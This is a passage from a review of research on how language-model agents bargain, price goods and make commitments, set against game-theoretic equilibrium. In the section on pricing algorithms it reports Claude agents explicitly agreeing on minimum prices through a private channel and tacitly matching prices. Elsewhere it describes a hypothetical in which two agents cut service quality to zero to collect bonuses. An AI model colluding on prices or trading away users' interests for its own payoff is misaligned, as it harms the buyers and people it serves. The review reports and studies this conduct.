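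Longer talks moved most of the models away from equilibrium again, although the prediction hadn't changed. With six messages, GPT-5.1's sellers got 74.5 percent of the surplus when they went first and 32.6 percent when they didn't. Erdogan and colleagues also scored how evenly agents shared the surplus, from 0 if one side took everything to 1 for an equal split. A 70–30 split scores 0.84. GPT-6 Sol's agreements averaged 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. Grok 4.7 stayed much closer to equilibrium, and its sellers still got 98.7 percent when they went first.

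A dislike of unequal splits can't easily explain this pattern, since GPT-6 Sol accepted very unequal splits when the talks were short. The models may have failed to reason backward from the last message, or the responding side may have used the extra turns to hold out for more. Either way, the number of messages affected the result when it should not have.

The largest losses came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer made an offer and each seller set an asking price, all at the same time and without discussion. The auction paired the highest offer with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the offer was at least as high as the asking price. The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and when they knew the exact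 figures.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With exact figures, sellers on all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten offered less relative to what the goods were worth to them. The auction usually paired buyers and sellers who could have gained from trading, but the buyers offered less than the sellers asked. In all six pairings of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tested, exact figures also lowered the total gain, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

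The auction had become a version of the demand game, with many possible equilibrium prices for each pair. If a seller whose cost is 80 asks for 110, and a buyer whose limit is 120 offers 90, they lose a trade worth 40. Agents that know less about each other may do better because they have less idea how much they can demand. Almost any rate of failure is consistent with equilibrium in the demand game, so the theory is consistent with these losses but could not have predicted that Claude Opus 5.5 would lose 30 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 less than two.

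Exact information is more useful when the agents have to find out which trades are worth making. In another game, two agents swapped goods that each valued differently. With two kinds of goods, learning the other side's exact values instead of just its ranking lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. GPT-6 Sol already found good trades from the rankings, and with exact values it made more counteroffers that raised its own gain but reduced the other side's by more. With ten kinds of goods, good trades were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

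Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator, which looked for the trade with the highest total gain and proposed it to both agents, who could still refuse. This produced nearly the maximum gain in markets where agents negotiating directly had done better without the exact values. The agents only had to accept or reject one proposal, instead of having to agree on one of many possible trades themselves.

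## Do greater capability and training bring agents closer to equilibrium?

The best argument that agents will move toward equilibrium is that their current deviations are mistakes. If a set of strategies isn't an equilibrium, at least one agent could earn more by changing its strategy. A buyer that signs contracts at a loss, or a seller that gives up valuable terms for nothing, costs its owner money. Developers have a reason to train these habits away, and more capable models should have fewer of them to begin with. As agents improve, each should respond better to the others' strategies, until none can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

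But an agent can also improve by replying better to opponents who aren't playing an equilibrium, and this may take it somewhere else entirely.

### Stronger reasoning

Early evidence for the trend came from the ultimatum game. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 plain instructions, instructions with ten examples of human choices, or instructions with the same examples and a reason the researchers had written for each. They concluded that better reasoning moved the results toward the theoretical prediction.

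Responders given plain instructions refused most even splits and became less willing to accept as offers rose above half, which makes little sense under any theory. Responders shown examples accepted every offer above half. GPT-4 proposers given plain instructions nearly always offered 50 of 100 coins, while those shown examples and reasons usually offered 40 or 45. The subgame-perfect offer is close to zero, so these lower offers moved only a small part of the way toward it. The prompts meant to improve reasoning also contained human choices, which the agents may have copied.

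GPT-4's grasp of the theory was also narrow. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* reports that the model had learned the textbook answer to the ordinary ultimatum game but didn't fully generalize it to a version with a third turn.

Newer models are much more reliable when one option is best whatever the other player does. In the harmony game, that option is to cooperate, which is also best for the pair. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models without extended reasoning often failed to cooperate because they reacted to the other player's reputation and emotions, which should have made no difference. Reasoning models cooperated in every round, even at the minimum setting for thinking effort.

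*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each told to maximize its own points, in four one-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the theory predicts that nobody cooperates. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

Without such an instruction, the trend disappears. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 490 stories structured as Prisoner's Dilemmas, such as one about a defense minister deciding whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. The table gives results for some of the models.

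| Model | Chose the cooperative option |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but further from equilibrium, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B cooperated about as often as Sonnet. If Claude values cooperation for its own sake, as Affonso suggests, greater capability won't bring its behavior to equilibrium.

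Some models stay close to an even split even when instructed otherwise. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested GPT-5.2 in the ultimatum game with instructions to be greedy, defined as proposing to keep at least 70 percent. When both players were told to be greedy, the proposer kept only 47 to 48 percent on average. However, each condition had just ten games, and a proposer who expects a greedy responder to refuse a low offer may have good reason to offer half.

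### Getting better at replying

Successive GPT models have also come closer to satisfying textbook axioms of rational choice, according to earlier work that Albayaydh and Zhao cite. Those axioms require an agent's own choices to be consistent, but an agent can satisfy them and still misjudge other agents.

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Teo lists a study in which language models picked numbers closer to 0 than people did. But if a crowd of people averages 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who picks 0 does badly. A very capable player picks 0 only if it expects the others to, so it should approach equilibrium no faster than its opponents do.

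One of the card games that Shadarevian and colleagues generated raises the same problem. It uses a jack, a queen and a king, and everyone can see who holds the queen. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack bluffs nine times in thirteen and the queen's holder does equally well by calling or folding. But most models in the tournament bet only when they had the king. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was right against those opponents. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which always called with the queen. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall but did worse than most models in this game.

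### A tournament of hagglers

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested how skill affects haggling when neither side knows the other's limit. Five models released in 2025 each played as buyer and seller against all five, including themselves. Every pairing haggled over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon, making 15,000 negotiations in total. Some price would have benefited both sides for 400 of the products, but none would for the other 200, so the right result there was no deal.

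The seller posted a price first, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. The agents made binding offers through a separate command, which distinguished them from prices mentioned in conversation. The table covers the 400 products for which a trade could produce a surplus. A model's share is the part of that surplus it got in completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals made as buyer | Deals made as seller |
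|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 got the best terms and also made the most deals, both as a seller and as a buyer, though a tough bargainer might be expected to lose more deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times the lowest price it would accept, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down faster than any other seller, giving up 55 percent of the distance between its price and that minimum each round. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than the rest.

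Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling strategy as price discrimination, which means charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. By starting with a high price and lowering it, o3 could test how hard a buyer would resist. It kept 88 percent of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68 percent against a copy of itself. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, paid more, and failed to reach a deal more often.

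These are correlations between models that differ in many ways. Every model also had a prompt recommending high opening positions and gradual concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model could carry out that advice.

The researchers didn't calculate an equilibrium, but the weaker buyers, like the Haiku agents in Project Deal, weren't playing best replies. As buyers bargaining with the same five sellers over the same products, o3 averaged 46 percent of the surplus and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 21 percent, counting failed talks as zero.

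Results for the 200 products that offered no gains from trade support the view that better agents make fewer mistakes. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. When o3 was both buyer and seller, it never sold at a loss. But the stronger models didn't converge on the same way of dividing the surplus. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split it almost evenly, while two copies of o3 gave the seller about two thirds.

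### Why some good deals fail even in equilibrium

Across all pairings, about 6 percent of talks failed even though a deal would have benefited both sides. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some such failures are unavoidable in equilibrium.

Suppose the buyer's limit and the seller's limit are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two trade whenever the buyer's limit is higher, unless somebody forces them to take part or adds money from outside. The same is true whenever the possible limits overlap so that the parties can't be sure beforehand whether a deal would benefit both.

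To see why, suppose a procedure asks both sides for their limits and makes them trade if the buyer's is higher. If a higher report means a higher price, the buyer will understate its limit. To make honesty a best reply, the procedure must charge the buyer the lowest amount it could have reported and still traded, which is the seller's limit. For the same reason, the seller must receive the buyer's limit. With limits of 70 and 50, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 70, so somebody else has to supply the 20 difference.

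The shortfall averages 16.7 per pair, as large as the entire surplus. An entry fee can't cover it, because a buyer with a limit near 0 or a seller with a limit near 100 expects to gain almost nothing and would stay away. Other payment rules that always produce the right trades leave the same shortfall. Haggling doesn't help either, because any equilibrium of a longer negotiation can be converted into a procedure like this one.

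In this example, even the best equilibrium loses about 16 percent of the possible surplus. The two sides can reach it by each writing down a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The buyer usually writes down less than its limit and the seller more than its own, so they trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. About 44 percent of the mutually beneficial deals fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

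The limits in the tournament came from different ranges, so we can't compare its 6 percent directly with these figures. Even a very low failure rate wouldn't prove that the agents were in equilibrium, because two agents who honestly told each other their limits would never miss a deal that benefited both, yet either could get better terms by lying. If better agents learn to exploit such honesty, they could come closer to equilibrium and lose more deals. This hadn't happened with o3, which had the highest deal rate.

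### What training did to smaller models

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then practiced against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score.

Imitation training made the models bargain harder. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8B model raised its share of the surplus from 22 to 41 percent. As a seller, the 14B model demanded so much that its deal rate fell from 97 to 49 percent. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes, lowering the buyer's share to 20 percent and raising the seller's deal rate to 99 percent. On most measures, the fully trained models finished within two percentage points of where they had started.

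When there was nothing to gain from a deal, 8B models selling to o3-mini, which they hadn't trained against, accepted a loss in 4 percent of cases before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the rise after reinforcement learning to their scoring. Part of the score was the model's share of the surplus, which counted as zero whether the model made no deal or made one at a loss, so it had no reason to prefer walking away.

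Reinforcement learning made the 8B buyer a worse bargainer against GPT-4.1, the opponent it had practiced on, even with failed talks counted as zero, so the scoring doesn't explain everything. After imitation, the buyer reached a deal about 70 percent of the time and averaged about 28 percent of the surplus across all talks. After reinforcement learning, it could have averaged no more than 20 percent even if it had closed every deal. This was a pilot study with one training opponent, and a better method might well succeed, but it does show that practice can move an agent away from a best reply.

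Training aimed more directly at equilibrium has also had mixed results. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) describes a method that first trains a model on examples, then against three pools of opponents. One test was a four-round negotiation over 10 units with no private information. A Qwen model's exploitability rose from 1.5 to 2 after the first stage, then fell to 0 after the second. A Gemma 4 model's exploitability rose from 0 to 3, then fell only to 2, so the model ended up easier to exploit than before training.

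### Why equilibrium worked in poker

Equilibrium methods had a major success in two-player poker, where Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat top professionals by playing an approximate equilibrium. Poker programs of this kind typically learn by reducing their regret. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) states the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If each player's average regret is at most ε, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching from its average strategy.

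Finding an equilibrium is so useful in these games because it doesn't matter which one you find. Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two equilibria. In one the players use s and t, and in the other they use s′ and t′. Write v(s, t) for what the first player wins when the strategies are s and t. Then

v(s, t) ≥ v(s′, t) ≥ v(s′, t′).

The first step holds because s is a best reply to t. The second holds because t′ is a best reply to s′, and in a zero-sum game the second player's best reply is whatever leaves the first player with the least. The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives

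v(s′, t′) ≥ v(s, t′) ≥ v(s, t).

All four values must therefore be equal, so the first player wins the same amount whether the two players take their strategies from the same equilibrium or from different ones. This is why a poker program can safely play its part of any equilibrium it finds, without knowing anything about its opponent.

In bargaining, the second step fails. If A asks for 60 in the 40/60 game, B's best reply is to ask for 40, which gives A everything it wanted, whereas asking for 60 would hurt A most. More computing power doesn't solve this problem. Two excellent programs can still do badly together if they find different equilibria, much as separately trained versions of DORA did in Diplomacy.

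Regret-reducing methods can also work where the theorem doesn't apply. Researchers have used them to build champion programs for poker with three or more players. But poker players can't create a surplus by reaching an agreement, and they have much less need than bargainers to settle on the same equilibrium.

### Algorithms that set prices

Sellers' pricing programs have had far more practice with each other than most bargainers will get. Suppose two sellers can each supply a product at a cost of 10, and 100 buyers will each pay up to 20 for it. The cheaper seller gets all the buyers, and the sellers split them if their prices match. If they choose prices only once, either will undercut a rival who charges more than 10, so the equilibrium price is about 10.

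In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple programs learn to set prices by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the one-round equilibrium price. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such prices depends on the timing of moves and on what the programs can observe.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models also set prices and earned profits above the competitive level. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026), three to eight Claude agents played a pricing game in which each was told to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

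These agents are far from equilibrium if we model each round as a separate game, but the sellers meet repeatedly, which can make a high price an equilibrium. If both charge 20, each earns 500 per round. A seller that charges slightly less earns nearly 1,000 once, but nothing afterward if this starts a permanent price war. With a discount factor of d, keeping the price at 20 is worth 500/(1 − d) in total, which is more than 1,000 if d is above 0.5. The high price is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, and so is any lower price above cost. With eight sellers, each gets a smaller share of the profit, so d must be at least 0.875.

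Whether equilibrium predicts behavior well therefore depends on which game the forecaster models. For example, if the sellers know which round is last, reasoning backward brings the predicted price down to cost in every round. The accuracy of the prediction also depends on how the agents learn. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents who learn to predict each other's next move, and respond only to that move, end up near an equilibrium of the one-round game. Agents who think about later rounds can settle on a higher price.

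High prices alone don't show that agents are playing an equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents may only be copying each other, in which case one of them could gain by undercutting. To test this, researchers have to make one agent cut its price and see how the others respond. When Calvano and colleagues did this, the rival program cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. Punishment of this kind can make a high price self-enforcing. Anthropic doesn't report such a test for the Claude agents.

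### When the only equilibrium is a disaster

Better agents might also reach an equilibrium that nobody wants. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two. People care only about the quality of the service. The agents care about it too, but each also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they choose the same.

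If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10 because the bonus outweighs the lost quality. The game is a version of the traveler's dilemma, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Each agent then gets 2, and people get a useless service. This is also the only rationalizable outcome, so equilibrium selection is not a problem. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals as close to people's as we like without changing the result.

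People stayed far from the equilibrium of the traveler's dilemma when the penalty was small, but Conitzer and Oesterheld write that typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff would converge to the disastrous equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues tested language models on a smaller version, with four possible claims from $2 to $5 and a bonus of $2, and the five newer models almost always chose the equilibrium option. Because the range of claims was narrow and the bonus was large relative to it, this result doesn't show what the models would do if the equilibrium were far below the highest claim and each undercut gained little.

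Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition among the models by letting the more successful ones become more common. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, competition lowered the average payoff in the four one-round games from 0.07 to 0.02. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, it raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99. Constant defection is an equilibrium of the repeated games too, so a forecaster could not have predicted from the equilibrium condition alone that cooperation would spread.

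## Would AIs that can bind themselves in advance reach an equilibrium?

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn from each other's earlier moves, but an AI that can bind itself in advance may settle a whole negotiation with a single decision, before it has dealt with the other side. DiGiovanni argues that such an AI may have good reason not to check what the other has committed to, even though checking would let it choose the best reply and so could help the two reach an equilibrium.

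### Choosing a program

In DiGiovanni's model, two AIs want the same resource, and each chooses a program to do its bargaining. The programs exchange demands and report what each AI will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource accordingly.

Bargaining begins once both agents know which program the other has committed to. Until then, an agent can limit its own options step by step. For example, it might promise never to accept less than half and choose the rest of its program later. It can also think, develop new ways to make commitments, and open or close channels of information about the other agent's commitments. One such channel could be a server that both agents trust and use to register their programs.

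Closing a channel can be a bargaining move. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. B could take advantage of the delay by committing to a high demand, but only if B expects A to notice and give way. By closing its channel, A shows B that an early commitment won't influence A. DiGiovanni adds that this is risky, because B might do the same.

The model rules out some common reasons for failed talks by assuming that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, such as about its strength in a conflict. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of the AIs' developers. It doesn't assume that the agents commit simultaneously or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. The puzzle is why agents that can make fully credible commitments would ever commit to incompatible demands.

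### Looking first

B could avoid a clash by reading A's program before choosing its own. But A can add a clause to its program that raises its demand if B looked before committing. An agent that looks probably intends to adapt to what it finds, so A can expect the higher demand to succeed. If A can't write such a clause, it can watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as B has looked.

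In the 40/60 game, suppose B thinks A will ask for 40 with probability q if B doesn't look. If B looks and A notices, A asks for 60 and B has to settle for 40. The table gives B's average payoff.

| What B does | Average payoff | If q is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks without A noticing | 60q + 40(1 − q) | 56 |
| Asks for 60 without looking | 60q | 48 |
| Looks, and A notices | 40 | 40 |

B would benefit from the information if it could get it secretly. If A can tell that B has looked, B does better to demand 60 without looking when 60q is more than 40, that is, when q is above 2/3. A cautious agent would need a higher q, since demanding 60 without looking can leave it with nothing.

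Suppose A reasons in the same way, and both agents put q at 0.8. Both go blind, ask for 60, and get nothing. Each expected to get 48 on average and could have had 40 for certain. Each chose the best option given its beliefs about the other, but those beliefs were wrong.

Aumann and Brandenburger showed that if agents know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's expectations, then those expectations are in equilibrium. But when agents can bind themselves in advance, one that seeks this knowledge risks getting the worse side of the deal. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for predicting Nash equilibrium that explicitly accounts for the incentive not to seek it.

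DiGiovanni explains why AIs can't be sure of avoiding a clash, but rejects the stronger claims that clashes are inevitable or that risking them is always rational. In this example, talks fail only when both agents are optimistic. If A puts q at 0.8 and B at 0.5, A goes blind, B looks, and they agree on 60–40.

### Backing down after a clash

Without looking, B could instead choose a program that lowers its demand if the two sides' demands are incompatible. In the 40/60 game, it would ask for 60 but drop to 40 if A also insisted on 60. This seems to give B the advantages of both demands, since it gets 60 from an agent that asks for 40 and never gets less than 40.

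But A's program can respond to this flexibility too, for example by demanding 60 if B's program would back down and 40 otherwise. B then gets 40 with a flexible program, when a stubborn one would have got 60. B faces the same choice as before, between a safe 40 and a gamble on 60, and prefers the gamble if it thinks the chance of success is above 2/3.

DiGiovanni points out that a related design, the renegotiation program, avoids this problem. It changes its behavior only if the other side makes the same demands it would make of a program that never renegotiates, so an agent that asks for more because it expects flexibility gets no flexibility. Such programs can produce a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

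### Sharing a decision procedure

Two agents that think alike might also coordinate without looking or backing down. A could commit to a fair demand because it expects B to reason the same way and do the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this idea to two identical AIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would cooperate, even though mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

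Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. An agent that follows evidential decision theory considers what its choice would indicate about the other agent. One that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice would bring about, so it will defect even against its twin, because its choice doesn't cause the twin's.

DiGiovanni replies that two agents can accept the same decision theory but use different decision procedures, where a decision procedure is the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice of program. They may describe the bargain to themselves differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when they can't calculate exactly. Even agents with the same procedure may have different evidence when they commit.

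Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models respond to being told that they think alike. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

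Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

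Two copies of one model don't always choose alike. If two separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 each cooperate with probability 0.7, they make the same choice only 58 percent of the time. Copies can also choose differently when they have different roles. In an ultimatum game, a DeepSeek model offered less than it would itself accept.

The models were also poor judges of whether a similarity score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher scores even when the prompt said the scores came from comparing random coin tosses. When Kundu and colleagues let models rate their own similarity to others after seeing the others' answers and explanations, the models gave high ratings even on a difficult exam where their answers often disagreed. An AI that judged similarity this badly could commit to a program while wrongly expecting its counterpart to do the same.

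### What copies would do in the 40/60 game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies can easily tell that they should both cooperate, because that is the best outcome they can reach by making the same choice. In the 40/60 game, making the same choice means getting 40 each or nothing. Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept for working out what similar agents would do in games like this. Suppose both agents use the same strategy, and each believes that if it switched, the other would make the same switch with probability b. The strategy is an equilibrium if neither then expects to gain by switching.

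When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which both sides use the same strategy. When b is 1, the agents choose whichever shared strategy is best for both. In the 40/60 game, the condition holds when each agent asks for 60 with probability

p = 1 / (3(1 + b)).

Agents that see no connection between their choices ask for 60 a third of the time, as in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. Exact copies ask for 60 only a sixth of the time. If the copies randomize separately, both ask for 60 one time in 36 instead of one in nine, and each averages 41.7 instead of 40. Thinking alike still gives neither copy a reason to be the one that gets 60.

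If the agents could ask for any amount, two copies could both ask for 50 and lose nothing. This works because the agents are in identical positions. When one owns the resource and the other wants to use it, or when one has much less to lose from a conflict, it may be unclear what counts as the same demand. Kundu and colleagues also show that between the two extremes, some games have no equilibrium of this kind.

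Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested similarity between models in a setting closer to bargaining. They paired 23 openly available models with one another and with copies of themselves, for 276 pairs in total. Before the games, they gave every model the same texts and compared the resulting patterns of internal activity. In one game, two models each demanded a share of a dollar, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than a dollar. The models played five rounds and saw each other's demands and reasoning after each round.

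More similar pairs tended to do better across four games of cooperation, including this one. Models from the same family were usually more alike than others, but a shared name is an unreliable sign of similarity. The least similar pair by the main measure was Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, two sizes of the same model. The results also don't isolate blind coordination, because after the first round the players could adjust to what they had seen.

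### Predicting a program from past behavior

An agent wouldn't need to look at the other side's program if it could predict it accurately in some other way. Defenders of equilibrium can argue that rational agents will have well-calibrated beliefs because they can study each other's past behavior. DiGiovanni replies that such data leave too much uncertain. Even Kalai and Lehrer's result about learning applies to players who meet repeatedly, whereas the most important bargain may happen only once, at higher stakes than anything before it.

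Clifton shows in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that even unlimited data can fail to settle the question. A model is unidentifiable if some other model predicts the same observations. In Clifton's example, a proposer has watched a responder play many ultimatum games. The responder accepts offers above 20 out of 100 and refuses lower ones.

The responder may refuse because it dislikes unfair offers, or because it hopes that a tough reputation will bring better offers later. Write F for how much it dislikes accepting an offer below 40, and I for what it expects to gain in future by refusing one. It accepts such an offer only if the offer is greater than F + I. Clifton compares two models:

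| Model | F, dislike of unfairness | I, future gain from refusing | Accepts offers above | Accepts in a final game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fairness | 15 | 5 | 20 | Above 15 |
| Mostly reputation | 5 | 15 | 20 | Above 5 |

Both models predict every observed decision equally well, so the proposer will never learn from these games which one is right. The proposer and responder then play a game that both know will be their last. Reputation no longer matters, and the responder accepts any offer greater than F.

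Under both models, the responder accepts an offer just above 15, which leaves the proposer with about 85. An offer just above 5 leaves the proposer with about 95 if the reputation model is right, but if the fairness model is right, the responder refuses and both get nothing. The proposer should therefore make the lower offer if it gives the reputation model a probability above 85/95, or about 89.5 percent. In Clifton's example, that probability starts at 90 percent and will still be 90 percent after a million observations, so the proposer should still make the lower offer.

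Clifton admits choosing the starting beliefs to produce a bad result. If the proposer had initially thought the two models equally likely, it would have made the safe offer. It could also have told the two models apart by watching the responder in games that the responder knew were final. The danger comes from applying evidence about one kind of situation to another, as an AI would have to do before its first high-stakes bargain with binding commitments. Some agents will also hide their motives. A responder that refuses low offers for the sake of its reputation wants others to believe that it would refuse them even if its reputation weren't at stake.

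Another argument is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni answers that only agents in the same cluster could do this. Evidence from today's models gives that answer some support. Affonso found that language models play alike in competitive games but cooperate at different rates depending on their developer and generation. Those models may not be rational enough to count against the argument, but their differences show that similar training data don't guarantee similar choices.

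A defender may also say that real behavior generally fits equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that people routinely depart from it, even in games with far fewer strategies than AIs would have if they could make conditional commitments. People did depart from equilibrium in the ultimatum experiments, though they converged on it in market games and the best-shot game. Tewolde and colleagues have tested language models that could agree on contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator, but those models are far less advanced than the AIs DiGiovanni has in mind, so both sides are still extrapolating.

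### Commitment races

DiGiovanni's argument builds on an older worry about agents that hurry to commit. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that judge every choice by its expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it thinks they will give in, and will give in to credible threats itself. The first agent to commit therefore gains a large advantage. In Chicken, for example, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

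The order of moves depends on when the agents learn about each other, which may differ from when they act. An agent that works out what its counterpart will demand has in effect moved second, even if the counterpart hasn't acted yet. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit before thinking very far.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

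One objection is that an advanced AI wouldn't make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit early, when they know less than they will later. A second objection is that people rarely carry out threats that would hurt themselves too. Kokotajlo answers that software could bind itself more easily than people can, and that people do get into fights that hurt both sides, especially where no authority can restrain them. Still, Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

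Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes the underlying difficulty as a trade-off. An agent that lets its choice depend on what the other side does can avoid a crash, but it also lets the other side influence it. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even if another choice looks better afterward. Some researchers hoped that such agents would avoid this problem.

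In a comment on Soto's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. In the 40/60 game, B could read A's program and still ask for 60. If A knew that reading its program wouldn't change B's demand, A would have no reason to ask for more just because B had read it.

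Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn freely, but replied that they must still decide in advance whether to act on what they learn. No rule gives the right answer for every set of starting beliefs, so two agents with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies. If A has also resolved to ask for 60 whatever it learns, both get nothing even though each knows exactly what the other will do. Knowing each other's strategies leads agents to equilibrium only if they are still willing to choose the best reply.

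Yudkowsky has also suggested how an agent could resist high demands without always refusing them. Suppose A considers 50 out of 100 fair and B demands 60. A accepts slightly less than five times in six, so B averages slightly less than 50 and would have done better to ask for 50. This removes the incentive to demand more, provided B foresees A's policy and responds to it. If B committed to 60 because it expected A to give in, the talks still fail about one time in six.

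The disagreement is partly about whether greater intelligence would make coordination easier. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto compares the problem to beating a copy of yourself at the board game Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve, because your opponent improves too. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also to get a larger share. Soto thought it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same approach and coordinate easily.

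*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay on artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could escape the race by committing before it simulated its counterpart. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author then claimed instead that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

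### Modeling the decision to look

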